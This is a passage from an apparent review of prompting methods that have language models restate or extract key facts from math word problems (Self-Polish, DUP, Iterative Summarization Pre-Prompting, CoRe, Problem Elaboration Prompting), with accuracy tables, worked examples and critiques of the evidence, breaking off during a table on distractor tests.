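Rephrase and Respond keeps every fact in the question, including those that don't matter. *Self-Polish* (Xi, Jin and colleagues, 2023) has the model remove irrelevant facts and rearrange the rest. Three later methods leave the problem as it is and have the model write out the key facts before solving it. They are Deeply Understanding the Problems (DUP), Iterative Summarization Pre-Prompting and a short instruction called CoRe.

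### How Self-Polish works

Self-Polish alternates between solving a problem and rewriting it.

1. The model answers the original problem.
2. It rewrites the problem and answers the new version.
3. If the two answers agree, the process stops.
4. If they differ, the model rewrites the new version and answers again. After two rewrites, the method returns the latest answer, even if it differs from the one before.

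The rewriting prompt can be a plain instruction, but giving the model pairs of original and rewritten problems worked better. The pairs show how to remove irrelevant facts, reorder the conditions so that related ones are together, and merge several conditions into one.

In Self-Polish, each rewrite of the problem starts from the previous one, and the solver receives only the latest version. A fact dropped in any rewrite therefore cannot be recovered, unlike in two-step Rephrase and Respond.

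In the paper's main example, Kylie makes 10 beaded necklaces on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, then 5 bracelets on Wednesday. A necklace takes 20 beads and a bracelet takes 10. Ada buys 2,000 tomatoes. The question is how many beads Kylie uses.

| Version | Main change | Model's answer |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | – | 120 |
| First rewrite | Drops the tomatoes and gives 12 necklaces in total | 155 |
| Second rewrite | Puts the beads per item next to the number of items | 290 |
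| Third rewrite | Gives 240 beads for necklaces and 50 for bracelets | 290 |

The last two answers agree, so the process stops and returns 290, the correct answer. The example includes a third rewrite to illustrate merging. With the usual limit of two, the method would have returned the 290 from the second rewrite.

### When rewriting becomes solving

The bead problem takes four operations: 10 + 2 = 12, 12 × 20 = 240, 5 × 10 = 50 and 240 + 50 = 290. The first rewrite completes one of them and the third completes two more, leaving only the final addition. The third version is still a restatement in the broad sense because the correct answer is still 290, but it already contains most of the solution.

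*Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule that a rewrite may not add intermediate results that would require solving the problem. The third bead rewrite breaks that rule, and the first arguably does too.

Xi and colleagues say Self-Polish differs from Least-to-Most because it merges conditions in parallel instead of solving sub-questions in sequence. The 240 and the 50 can be worked out in either order, but the 240 depends on the 12 from the first rewrite, so the rewrites are also partly sequential.

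The prompts teach the model to do this by example. In one pair, cream cheese at half the price of a $10 cheddar becomes cream cheese at $5. In another, a sister who will be 16 in five years becomes a sister who is 11 now. One sample output goes further and identifies the winner of a race. The original problem is to find by how many seconds the faster of two relay teams will win, and the second rewrite changes this to how much faster Team A will finish than Team B. The model had to compute or guess which team wins, and the totals are close, at 220 and 222 seconds.

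A model that solves part of the problem while rewriting it can also make mistakes in the rewrite. Even the example pairs contain such mistakes. In one, three people weigh 135 kg in total and two of them weigh 80 kg together, but the rewritten problem gives the third person's weight as 45 kg instead of 55. In another, the original problem asks how two partners should share a year's profits after each withdraws part of their investment halfway through, and the answer is 9:14. The rewritten version asks for the ratio of their remaining investments, which is 1:2 and isn't among the answer options.

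The restatement of the jam problem in the first section doesn't solve any part of it, but restating it as "Mara sold 24 jars at 4 euros each" would solve most of it.

### What Self-Polish gained in 2023

The table gives accuracy in percent for text-davinci-003. MultiArith contains short problems that take several arithmetic steps, and MathQA contains multiple-choice problems. Each row with rewriting shows the variant with the highest average. In the row without chain-of-thought, that variant used example pairs chosen for variety, and in the other two it used pairs chosen for complexity.

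| Solving method | Rewriting | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP | MultiArith | MathQA | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | No | 15.8 | 28.3 | 72.9 | 35.1 | 28.2 | 36.1 |
| Answer only | Yes | 24.3 | 30.3 | 72.9 | 56.7 | 28.2 | 42.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | No | 56.1 | 44.9 | 80.3 | 90.8 | 41.0 | 62.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | Yes | 58.1 | 47.3 | 81.3 | 90.2 | 43.2 | 64.0 |
| Least-to-Most | No | 59.3 | 42.1 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 39.0 | 61.4 |
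| Least-to-Most | Yes | 62.9 | 47.6 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 40.6 | 64.3 |

Without chain-of-thought, Self-Polish raised the average by 6.4 points, and two thirds of that came from MultiArith. The SVAMP score didn't change, although Self-Polish is meant to fix the irrelevant facts and changed phrase order in SVAMP's problems. With chain-of-thought, the gain on MultiArith disappeared. This pattern suggests that rewriting helped mainly by letting a model that had to answer immediately do intermediate arithmetic in the rewritten problem. Xi and colleagues also tested Self-Polish on problems with planted distractors, which is a better measure of how well it cleans up a problem.

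*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation by testing two skills separately. In one test, a model only had to write the expression for a word problem, such as 12 × (50/60) for someone who earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes. In another, it received the expression and had to calculate the result. Across four Llama and Qwen models, chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 points on calculating but only 17.6 on writing the expression. When letters replaced the numbers, the gain on writing the expression was 6.7 points. A rewrite that does some of the calculation should therefore help a lot without chain-of-thought and much less with it. These models are newer and smaller than text-davinci-003, so the gains may differ in size for that model.

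Least-to-Most gained about twice as much from rewriting as chain-of-thought did, with all three ways of choosing the examples. Xi and colleagues take this to mean that a model splits a problem better when it understands the problem better. This interpretation fits Liao and colleagues' argument that splitting methods are vulnerable to a bad problem statement. But the two methods' best averages with rewriting were almost the same, so part of the difference in gains may only reflect Least-to-Most's lower starting point.

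Repeating the rewrite added little. With the example pairs chosen for variety, one rewrite brought the answer-only average to 41.7%, compared with 42.5% for the full method.

The stopping rule is also a weak check, because the model can make the same mistake on two versions of a problem. In one case, a teacher had 38 worksheets to grade, graded 4 and received another 15. The model answered the original problem correctly with 49. In the first rewrite, 15 more worksheets arrived "after grading 4 worksheets", and the model added 15 to 38 and got 53. It got 53 again on the second, nearly identical rewrite, so the method accepted that answer and discarded the correct one. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule tests whether the answers agree, not whether the problem is now well stated.

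Still, Self-Polish seems to do more than give the model extra attempts. When GPT-3.5 Turbo sampled 20 solutions per problem and took the most common answer, rewriting the problems added 1.6 to 5.1 points on AQuA and MathQA.

### Deeply Understanding the Problems

Semantic misunderstandings were the most common type of error in the Plan-and-Solve error count, and planning barely reduced them. In *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed DUP to target these errors. It has three stages and uses no examples.

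1. The model extracts the core question from the problem.
2. It lists the information in the problem that is useful for answering that question.
3. It receives the original problem again, with the list and the core question as a hint, and solves it step by step.

For the jam problem, the core question might be how much money Mara received for three quarters of the jars she had left. The list should then include the 40 jars, the 8 that broke on the way, the share sold and the price, but not the sister's age.

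The "core question" can be a restatement of the whole problem. In one sample, a party has 10 sets of tables with 6 chairs each, and 11 people are sitting down. The question the model extracted contained all three numbers.

Zhong and colleagues compared DUP with three other prompts in a zero-shot setting. The averages in the table cover six sets of arithmetic problems, and all figures are in percent.

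| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo, average | GPT-4, GSM8K | GPT-4, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain-of-thought | 78.9 | 80.9 | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Least-to-Most | 77.5 | 82.6 | 92.1 | 89.7 |
| PS+ | 79.3 | 81.2 | 94.3 | 91.4 |
| DUP | 82.3 | 84.9 | 97.1 | 92.9 |

The 97% in the paper's title is the score of GPT-4's June 2023 version. The model already scored 94.6% with the step-by-step sentence, so with DUP it solved about 33 more of the 1,319 problems, nearly half the number it had missed. But Vendrow and colleagues found that about 5% of GSM8K's items are faulty, so the last few points on this set are a poor measure of understanding.

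Part of DUP's gain came from the wording of its final instruction. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the third stage alone scored 80.3% on GSM8K, 1.4 points above chain-of-thought. Adding the list of facts raised the score to 81.7%, and then adding the core question raised it to 82.3%. On AQuA, the same additions raised the score from 54.7% to 58.2% and then to 60.2%. The list of facts therefore seems to matter more than the core question.

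The quality of the extraction mattered too. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better when GPT-4 extracted the question and the facts, and worse when Llama 2 70B did. Separate calls seem less important, because one prompt with all three stages did about as well.

#### Did the misreadings go away?

Zhong and colleagues sampled 300 GSM8K problems and sorted GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers into the usual three categories, once by prompting GPT-3.5 and once by hand. Each cell shows the number of errors with chain-of-thought, then with DUP.

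| Error | Judged by GPT-3.5 | Judged by hand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic misunderstanding | 54 → 33 | 64 → 39 |
| Calculation | 18 → 9 | 6 → 2 |
| Missing step | 10 → 2 | 12 → 3 |
| All | 82 → 44 | 82 → 44 |

By hand count, DUP reduced semantic misunderstandings by 39%, a better result than Plan-and-Solve's. But it reduced the other two kinds of error by larger percentages, including 75% for missing-step errors, so the share of errors that were misunderstandings rose from 78% to 89%. DUP removed more misunderstandings in absolute terms because there were more to remove, so the count doesn't show that it acts on misreading in particular.

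The error counts also don't match the accuracy scores. A drop from 82 errors to 44 in 300 problems is a gain of 12.7 points, but DUP gained only 3.4 points over chain-of-thought on the full test set. Most of the mismatch is in the chain-of-thought scores, which were 72.7% in the sample and 78.9% on the full set. Chain-of-thought also did nearly 5 points worse in the MultiArith and coin task samples than in the main results. Zhong and colleagues call the samples random and don't explain the difference. The true reduction in misreadings is probably much smaller than 25 in 300.

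The categories are also problematic, since the judging prompt defined the first as "semantic misunderstanding or lack of commonsense concepts" and grouped hallucination with missing steps. The judge saw the problem, the wrong response and the correct one, and had to choose a single label. GPT-3.5 and the human coders disagreed about calculation errors, counting 18 and 6 for the baseline. Zhong and colleagues consider the counts close enough to validate the method, but they compare only totals, which can hide disagreement about individual answers.

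The coin task shows how broad the first category is. The human coders labelled all 31 of the baseline's errors on this task as semantic misunderstandings, but the question is hard to misread, and the model seems more likely to have lost track of the flips.

### Rating and merging pieces of information

Iterative Summarization Pre-Prompting condenses the extracted facts into a single summary. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Before Reasoning*, have the model list the things a problem mentions and describe each one. The model then rates the reliability of each description from 0 to 1, merges the two lowest-rated descriptions into one, and rates the list again. It repeats this until one description is left, then uses it to help solve the original problem.

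In the paper's example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. The model rated its notes on the white and blue fibre at 0.87 and 0.84, and those on "bolts" and "robe" at 0.42 and 0.37. It merged the two lower-rated notes. The final description lists 2 bolts of blue fibre and 1 of white, and defines the total as their sum. As in the bead problem, only the last addition remains to be done. The description contains a plan as well as facts, because it specifies that addition.

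Zhu and colleagues argue for merging the weakest notes because these often hold complementary fragments, while the strongest tend to repeat the obvious. Their results on GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this. Across four arithmetic datasets and two on everyday knowledge, chain-of-thought averaged 73.8%, adding the unmerged notes gave 76.6%, and the full method, which merges the weakest notes, gave 79.2%. Merging the highest-rated notes instead gave only 75.1%. With two small Llama 2 models, however, merging the weakest notes improved on the unmerged version by less than a point.

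The method helped a stronger model much less. On GSM8K, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 76.2% to 83.4% but GPT-4o-mini only from 92.3% to 92.4%, a difference of about one problem. In the same comparison, RE2, which only repeats the question, scored 81.2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so repeating the question gave most of the gain without any extraction, rating or merging.

Zhu and colleagues examined 100 of the method's errors from each set. On AQuA, 38% came from extracting information, 12% from the summaries and 10% from the final reasoning. On GSM8K, the shares were 21%, 10% and 32%. Identifying the step that failed is more informative than calling an error a misunderstanding. But more than a third of the errors in each set remain unexplained, and there is no matching analysis of errors made without the method, so we can't tell from these results whether the model understood the problems better.

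### Longer stories and the CoRe prompt

If extraction helps a model find the relevant facts, it should help more on longer problems. *Can LLMs Solve Longer Math Word Problems Better?* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with E-GSM, a set of GSM8K problems that GPT-4 Turbo had lengthened with story details. Over four rounds, the average length grew from 77 to 386 tokens, while the facts, their order and the answer were supposed to stay the same.

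The answers didn't always stay the same when problems were lengthened. In one original problem, a mother buys cocoa, laundry detergent and pasta for $15 and pays with $20, so her change is $5. In the longer version, she also picks up "a few more items" before she pays, which makes the change impossible to work out. Xu and colleagues present this as an example of excellent quality. Human annotators rated only 11 of 200 longer problems as poor, and automatic filters removed many others, but some of the drop in accuracy on long problems may come from such defects.

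CoRe, short for Condition-Retrieving Instruction, tells the model to understand the problem, list the known conditions, identify the goal and then think step by step, all in one response. It asks for numbers and quantitative relationships "along with their contexts", which should prevent the bare lists of numbers that caused trouble in the fixed pipelines of Bu and colleagues.

In one problem, Shannon cools her coffee by 65 degrees. Each ice cube cools it by 13 degrees and weakens it by 12 millilitres, and she also adds 15 millilitres of cream. With chain-of-thought, the model calculated that 5 ice cubes weaken the coffee by 60 millilitres but left out the cream. With CoRe, it listed the cream among the conditions and reached the correct total of 75 millilitres.

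The table gives accuracy in percent on the original problems and on the longest versions.

| Model | Original, chain-of-thought | Original, CoRe | Longest, chain-of-thought | Longest, PS+ | Longest, CoRe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.89 | 83.40 | 64.42 | 65.45 | 69.76 |
| Gemini Pro | 83.70 | 83.70 | 63.36 | 63.76 | 68.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.40 | 93.18 | 77.90 | 79.87 | 80.15 |
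| Claude 3 Opus | 94.09 | 95.38 | 80.99 | 80.81 | 82.30 |

As expected, CoRe helped more on long problems for the two weaker models and GPT-4o-mini. For Claude 3 Opus, the gain was 1.3 points at both lengths. All four models still lost at least 13 points between the original and the longest versions, so listing the conditions recovered only a small part of the loss. On GPT-4o-mini, CoRe barely outperformed PS+.

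#### Higher accuracy, unchanged understanding

Xu and colleagues then asked whether CoRe worked by improving the model's understanding or its reasoning. They measured understanding by comparing the whole solution with the problem text. A separate model turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score was

informativeness = (1 + cos(h, s)) / 2,

where h is the vector of the solution, s is the vector of the problem, and the cosine is higher the more similar the two are. For reasoning, they compared the solution with a correct one. They looked for the closest match to each correct step and took the worst of these matches as the score, so a solution that leaves out a step should score low.

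CoRe improved the missing-step score but hardly changed informativeness. Xu and colleagues conclude that CoRe improves reasoning, and suggest that a model's ability to understand language is mostly fixed before prompting. This contradicts the explanation behind DUP, a similar prompt.

The evidence is weak, because informativeness measures shared subject matter more than comprehension. A solver who correctly ignores a long description of the supermarket will write a solution that resembles the problem less, so the score should fall as a story gets longer, even if the solver understands it perfectly. The score is also likely to miss the errors that matter most. If one solution takes three quarters of 40 jars and another takes three quarters of 32, their vectors would be very similar, because both are about the same jars, market and money.

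The missing-step score has the opposite weakness, since it can count misreadings as reasoning errors. The solution that left out Shannon's cream lacks a step, but the model may have skipped that step because it overlooked the cream in the text. If CoRe fixes such errors by making the model notice a fact, the improvement looks like better reasoning.

A manual check by Xu and colleagues fits badly with a sharp division between the two. Of 50 failures on the longest problems, 23 came from wrongly extracted conditions and the rest from flawed reasoning. Misreading was still common, but the paper gives no comparable count for ordinary chain-of-thought, so it is unclear whether CoRe reduced it.

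The test by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to what both studies wanted to measure, because the model has to write only the expression, not calculate the answer. A model that writes 3/4 × (40 − 8) × 4 for the jam problem has understood it, even if it then miscalculates, while one that writes 3/4 × 40 × 4 has not. When letters replaced the numbers, Llama 3 8B wrote the right expression without chain-of-thought for only 45.7% of problems, and the larger Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%, so a preparatory prompt would have plenty of room to help. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested their prompts this way.

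## Problem Elaboration Prompting, compared directly with the three splitting methods

Problem Elaboration Prompting (PEP) has a model divide the whole problem statement into short segments and explain each one before solving. Liao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and compared it with Least-to-Most, Plan-and-Solve and Self-ask on the same model. Their paper is one of the few to directly compare restating a problem with decomposing it.

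### The argument against splitting first

Least-to-Most splits the final question into sub-questions and, according to Liao and colleagues, ignores the rest of the description. Plan-and-Solve drafts its steps from the model's first reading of the description. If the description puts a condition at the end or includes an irrelevant number, the model can plan steps for the wrong problem and then follow them. Liao and colleagues say most studies overlook this because they assume the given information is concise and relevant.

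Committing to a list early makes this worse. *Reason from Future* (2025), which introduces a method that works backwards from the goal, objects that the sub-questions in Least-to-Most may be wrong or incomplete because the model fixes them before it has any intermediate results. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) argues that Plan-and-Solve often assumes every subtask will succeed as planned, so early errors can spread. Self-ask is less exposed, though its first follow-up question still depends on how the model read the problem.

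*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) provides some evidence for the argument from inside the models. It describes four internal stages in solving a word problem: recognising the type of problem, choosing the operations, attaching numbers to them, and calculating. Qu and Gomes traced the damage from an irrelevant clause to the second stage, so a written plan could record a choice of operations that the clause had already corrupted.

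But ordinary chain-of-thought also starts from the problem statement as written, so the argument counts against splitting in particular only if a bad statement hurts splitting more than chain-of-thought. Splitting can also help a model read a problem correctly, as in the DROP passage about Killigrew, where asking for two dates kept the model from using the second marriage.

### Cutting and explaining

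The zero-shot instruction tells the model to break the question into smaller segments, "elucidating each segment as you rephrase it", and then to solve the problem step by step. In the notation from the first section, this turns P = (X, y₀) into

P′ = ({x′₁, x′₂, …, x′ₘ}, y′₀),

with at least as many segments as the original had statements. The model solves the problem with both P and P′ in front of it. As with two-step Rephrase and Respond, it can therefore recover a fact that the new version leaves out.

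For the jam problem, an elaboration might look like this:

> Segment 1: Mara sold three quarters of the jars she had left. "The jars she had left" means the jars she still had when she reached the market.
>
> Segment 2: She charged 4 euros for each jar she sold.
>
> Segment 3: She had made 40 jars. This is the number before anything happened to them.
>
> Segment 4: Her sister is 12 years old. This doesn't affect the jars.
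>
> Segment 5: 8 jars broke on the way, so she couldn't sell them.
>
> Segment 6: How much money did she take? This means the total from the jars she sold.

The facts are still in their original order and the sister is still mentioned, whereas Self-Polish would try to reorder the facts and remove the sister. PEP relies on the explanations to show how the facts are related. The explanation for segment 1 matters most here because it connects "left" to the journey. If the model had only copied the sentence, the cut would have separated "the jars she had left" from the breakages that give the phrase its meaning.

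The method can work even when the elaboration is partly wrong. In the video game example from the first section, the elaboration kept Brian's loss of 5 games at the end and used B for both Brian and Bobby, which produced the equation B = 3B − 5. The model still applied the loss first and got the right answer, 40.

Liao and colleagues sorted 200 elaborations by form. Declarative sentences made up 47%, questions without answers 23%, and question-and-answer pairs 19.5%. The questions look like those in Least-to-Most, but most are about something the problem already states. For a problem about a vase of roses, the first question was how many roses were in the vase initially, and the model copied the answer, 7, from the problem. The remaining 10.5% also contained sub-questions, planning instructions or reasoning, mostly when the problem included instructions or answer options.

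The evidence for PEP's specific instruction is weaker than the evidence for the method. Liao and colleagues had ChatGPT write candidate instructions and tested five of them on 200 GSM8K training problems with the March 2023 release of gpt-3.5-turbo. The best one scored 87%, compared with 84% for the better of two chain-of-thought instructions. The most detailed one, which asked for precise vocabulary and an analysis of implicit messages, scored only 62%. The best instruction's lead over chain-of-thought was six problems, and on the GSM8K test set the same model did worse with PEP than with chain-of-thought.

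### Large gains on one model

The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent with chain-of-thought alone, then with elaboration added. SingleEq contains short problems that a single equation can solve.

| Test set | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 50.19 → 60.12 | 80.44 → 78.92 |
| SVAMP | 72.1 → 75.7 | 78.8 → 79.8 |
| AQuA | 38.19 → 40.55 | 55.12 → 57.09 |
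| SingleEq | 87.40 → 90.35 | 91.93 → 91.93 |
| Average | 61.97 → 66.68 | 76.57 → 76.94 |

The gain of 9.93 points on GSM8K, by far the largest in the table, amounts to about 131 more problems solved. The newer model solved about 20 fewer problems on the same set with elaboration. A later release of gpt-3.5-turbo also did slightly worse, falling from 82.56% to 82.03%, and results on four open-weight models from the Llama and Mistral families were mixed.

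Part of the large gain probably comes from a weak baseline. With "Let's think step by step", text-davinci-003 scored 56.4% on GSM8K in Wang and colleagues' tests and 59.0% in Xu and colleagues' re-reading tests. Liao and colleagues put a slightly different sentence before the problem and got 50.19%. Their 60.12% with elaboration is within a point of the 59.3% that Wang and colleagues reported for PS+. Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, but a gain of one to four points seems more realistic than ten.

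Liao and colleagues also had the model write a Python program for each problem, which a computer then ran. The model still has to understand the problem to write the program, so a gain from better reading should mostly remain. With text-davinci-003, elaboration's gain on SVAMP was 3.0 points, compared with 3.6 with ordinary chain-of-thought. On GSM8K, the gain shrank to 0.9 points. This fits the design of SVAMP, whose problems have added facts and changed phrase order. On GSM8K, elaboration may have helped mainly with working out the answer. Or writing the program may have served part of the same purpose as elaboration, because the program template required the model to start by defining variables.

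With voting over 20 sampled solutions, elaboration raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.70% to 90.98% but lowered it by 1.2 points on AQuA. For this model, the effect was small and could be positive or negative.

### Side by side with the splitting methods

The direct comparison used gpt-3.5-turbo with worked examples in the prompt. The table gives approximate average accuracy over four test sets when the prompt had four examples. The last column is the first score plus the gain.

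| Prompt | Without elaboration (%) | Gain (points) | With elaboration (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain-of-thought | 80.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Least-to-Most | 79.9 | 1.6 | 81.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 77.9 | 1.5 | 79.4 |
| Self-ask | 76.7 | 3.2 | 79.9 |

None of the three splitting methods beat plain chain-of-thought, and Self-ask and Plan-and-Solve did clearly worse. All three gained more from elaboration than chain-of-thought did, as we'd expect if an unexamined problem statement hurts splitting more than it hurts chain-of-thought. But Self-ask and Plan-and-Solve also had more room to improve. Least-to-Most is the fairest comparison because it started level with chain-of-thought, and it gained only 0.6 points more.

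The scores after elaboration support the argument less well. Plan-and-Solve and Self-ask still scored more than a point below chain-of-thought under the same conditions, and Plan-and-Solve with elaboration scored below chain-of-thought without it. If the problem statement were the main reason these methods trailed, clarifying it should have let them catch up. Something else, such as the format or the examples, was lowering their scores.

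With one example instead of four, Least-to-Most beat plain chain-of-thought, 79.9% to 78.5%. Using four examples raised chain-of-thought by 1.5 points but did not improve Least-to-Most. Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern on GSM8K, where Least-to-Most lost its lead once both methods had better examples. With one example, elaboration added very little to Least-to-Most. The Problem Elaboration Prompting paper reports a gain of 0.65 points, but the scores it lists differ by only 0.15.

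Self-ask did worst with one example, scoring 61.11% on GSM8K, more than 20 points below the model's zero-shot chain-of-thought score. Liao and colleagues attribute at least some of Self-ask's difficulties to its format. The original template ends by asking whether follow-up questions are needed, and they found that the model wrote "Yes" or "No" and then stopped, especially with one example. They therefore filled in "Yes" and the start of the first follow-up question. This made the model continue, but it also removed the option of asking no follow-up questions.

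The examples may have put Self-ask at a further disadvantage. Liao and colleagues took the chain-of-thought and Least-to-Most examples from Zhou and colleagues, who had designed them for GSM8K. GPT-4 then adapted these for the other methods. The Self-ask versions end inconsistently, since some draw a separate final answer from the follow-ups and others make the original question the last follow-up. The task was also far from Self-ask's original use, which was to combine facts that the question doesn't state.

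The other two methods also differed from their original forms. In the Least-to-Most prompt, the model wrote the sub-questions and answers in a single response instead of separate calls. The Plan-and-Solve prompt included examples, although the method was designed to be zero-shot. One of the four Least-to-Most examples, about what Carla paid for two bags of sweets at 75% off, doesn't split the problem, because its only "sub-question" is the original question. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence about these particular prompts but weaker evidence about the methods in general.

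### Other tests of explaining against planning

Three other studies compare a splitting prompt with one that restates or explains the question. Yugeswardeenoo, Zhu and O'Brien (2024), in *Question-Analysis Prompting Improves LLM Performance in Reasoning Tasks*, told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain the problem in at least n words and then solve it, and tested five values of n. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges covering the other four values of n.

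| Prompt | GSM8K | AQuA | SAT maths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Problem alone | 78.7 | 52.8 | 70.9 |
| Chain-of-thought, eight examples | 79.0 | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| PS+ | 74.7 | 35.0 | 70.9 |
| Explain in at least 150 words | 78.5 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Explain, other lengths | 67.1–77.8 | 39.4–53.9 | 35.0–75.0 |

At its best length, explaining beat PS+ on all three sets, but it did no better than the bare problem on GSM8K. The best length is also hard to pick before seeing the scores. The shortest setting did badly partly because the model stopped before it had finished, as it did in 51% of its SAT answers. The low PS+ score on AQuA is suspicious too, since text-davinci-003, an older model, scored 46.0% with PS+ in Wang and colleagues' tests. GPT-4 Turbo also scored 26 points lower with PS+ than with the bare problem on AQuA, but the two scores were within a point of each other on the other two sets.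 The low AQuA scores look more like trouble with the answer format than a failure of planning.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also tried the instruction without a minimum length. The model usually skipped the explanation and started solving, and its responses were no different from those without a prompt. This supports the earlier suspicion about Plan-and-Solve that telling a model to understand a problem does little unless the prompt makes the model write something down.

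*Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis* (Yin and Carenini, 2025) tested the instruction "Let's analyze the intent of the question and then answer." Most responses began by restating the question. On Llama 3 8B, the instruction averaged 61.13% over five sets covering knowledge, reasoning and programming, compared with 60.43% for chain-of-thought and 60.10% for Plan-and-Solve. In *Read Before You Think* (2025), the retitled study by Han and colleagues, a decomposition prompt and Plan-and-Solve tied on GSM8K, both 1.5 points below the study's step-by-step reading prompt.

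So the prompts that rework the question usually score slightly higher. But each of these studies, including the one by Liao and colleagues, introduced the prompt that scored highest in it, and most of the margins are small enough that better tuning of the other prompts could close them.

### How separate the two approaches are

PEP splits the problem statement and explains the pieces. The splitting resembles decomposition, but Least-to-Most divides the question into subproblems to solve, while PEP divides the statement into pieces of information already given. Still, if dividing a text were useful in itself, splitting the statement without explaining it should help.

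In the paper's ablation, which tests parts of the instruction separately, cutting alone scored 82.50%, explaining alone 82.57% and both together 82.67%. The 0.17-point spread is about two problems in a thousand, too small to rank the three. The differences are larger in the tests on the March 2023 release of gpt-3.5-turbo.

| Instruction | GSM8K (%) | AQuA (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chain-of-thought only | 80.44 | 55.12 |
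| Cut only | 78.17 | 53.15 |
| Explain only | 78.70 | 62.6 |
| Cut, then explain | 78.92 | 57.09 |
| Explain, then cut | 76.27 | 54.33 |

These scores don't support Liao and colleagues' conclusion that both parts are crucial. Explaining alone scored highest on AQuA, 5.5 points above the full method, and was only about three problems behind it on GSM8K. Cutting alone did worse than chain-of-thought on both sets. Any improvement came mostly from the explanation, which makes PEP very similar to Rephrase and Respond.

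PEP's worked examples mix the approaches more than its instruction does. In one of the four, the elaboration turns "twice 30 years old" into 60, which is already a calculation. The elaboration about Carla's sweets is closer to a plan, with segments for calculating the discounted price and then multiplying by two. It also mistakes the discount, 75% of $6.00, for the discounted price, an error that the solution below it corrects. So some of the improvement from elaboration in the few-shot comparison may have come from planning.

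Later papers draw the line between splitting a problem and restating it in different places. Zhang and colleagues count decomposition as one of three families of statement rewriting. *Solving Math Word Problems Using Estimation Verification and Equation Generation* (2025) uses "decomposition" to mean separating a problem's statements from its question, before a model turns them into equations for a symbolic solver. Wang and Zhang's method analyses the problem before planning, and its planning prompt kept the stages apart by requiring the plan to follow the analysis faithfully and banning calculation until the plan was complete. Without such rules, a model that is explaining a problem easily starts to solve it.

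### When elaboration breaks a problem

Liao and colleagues print two examples of elaboration failing. In the first, a firm charges $129 to install 4 mirrors, 2 shelves, 1 chandelier and 10 pictures, and $15 for each additional item. Angela has 6 mirrors, 2 chandeliers and 20 pictures. The elaboration included the question of how many additional items she needed, with the answer 28, which counts everything she has. The model therefore gave a price of $549. Only 13 items go beyond the package, so the correct price is $324.

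The elaboration changed the meaning of "additional" while answering a question that needed a calculation. Liao and colleagues label this elaboration as mixed. Least-to-Most could have produced the same sub-question and the same wrong answer.

The second failure comes from the restating itself. Mrs Harrington buys 12 boxes of 20 oranges, gives 2 boxes each to her mother and sister, then keeps a quarter of the oranges and sells the rest. The elaboration dropped "then" and recorded only that she kept a quarter. The model took a quarter of all 240, which is 60, and concluded that she sold 100. A quarter of the 160 she had left is 40, so she sold 120. The breakages in the jam problem present the same difficulty. PEP can create the fault it was designed to fix when it turns a well-ordered story into a set of facts with no order.

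Cutting a problem into segments can also separate two numbers that belong together. In another case, Bernice "drove 325 kilometers for 4 days" of a 1,955-kilometre journey. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model multiplied the two numbers and found that 655 kilometres remained. The elaboration put the distance and the number of days in separate segments, and the model subtracted 325 only once, leaving 1,630.

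At least one failure that Liao and colleagues attribute to elaboration began after the model had restated the problem accurately. A plumber charges $35 "per hour, or part thereof", and a job takes 2.25 hours. With chain-of-thought, the model correctly billed three hours. With PEP, it copied "or part thereof" into its elaboration but billed 2.25 hours. Liao and colleagues suggest that concentrating on the stated facts can keep a model from making wider connections, but here the condition appeared in both the problem and the elaboration, and the model still didn't use it.

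## Problems with irrelevant or missing facts: testing what each method assumes

Liao and colleagues argue that splitting methods take the problem statement as given, so a bad statement should mislead them. A researcher can test this directly by adding an irrelevant fact to a problem that a model already solves and seeing if the answer changes. Missing facts are a different kind of test, because neither careful reading nor rewording can supply them.

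### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a test set called GSM-IC. They took 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added one irrelevant sentence just before the final question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares the ages of Claire's father and Jessica twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

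The added sentences varied in three ways: whether they were on the problem's topic, whether they mentioned one of its characters (as in "Jeanne's neighbor"), and whether their numbers were similar in size to the problem's own. Combining these gave 58,052 variants. The main tests used 4,000 of them, or about 40 per base problem, and reported two scores:

micro accuracy = variants solved / all variants

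macro accuracy = base problems with every variant solved / all base problems

Macro accuracy is much stricter, since a base problem counts as failed if the model misses even one of its roughly 40 variants. It also depends on how many variants each problem has, so macro scores from samples of different sizes aren't comparable.

The table gives the results in percent. The rows with voting use 20 sampled solutions per problem.

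| Model | Prompt | Original problems | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| code-davinci-002 | Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 44 | 29.0 | 1 |
| code-davinci-002 | Python program | 83 | 54.4 | 5 |
| code-davinci-002 | Chain-of-thought | 95 | 72.4 | 6 |
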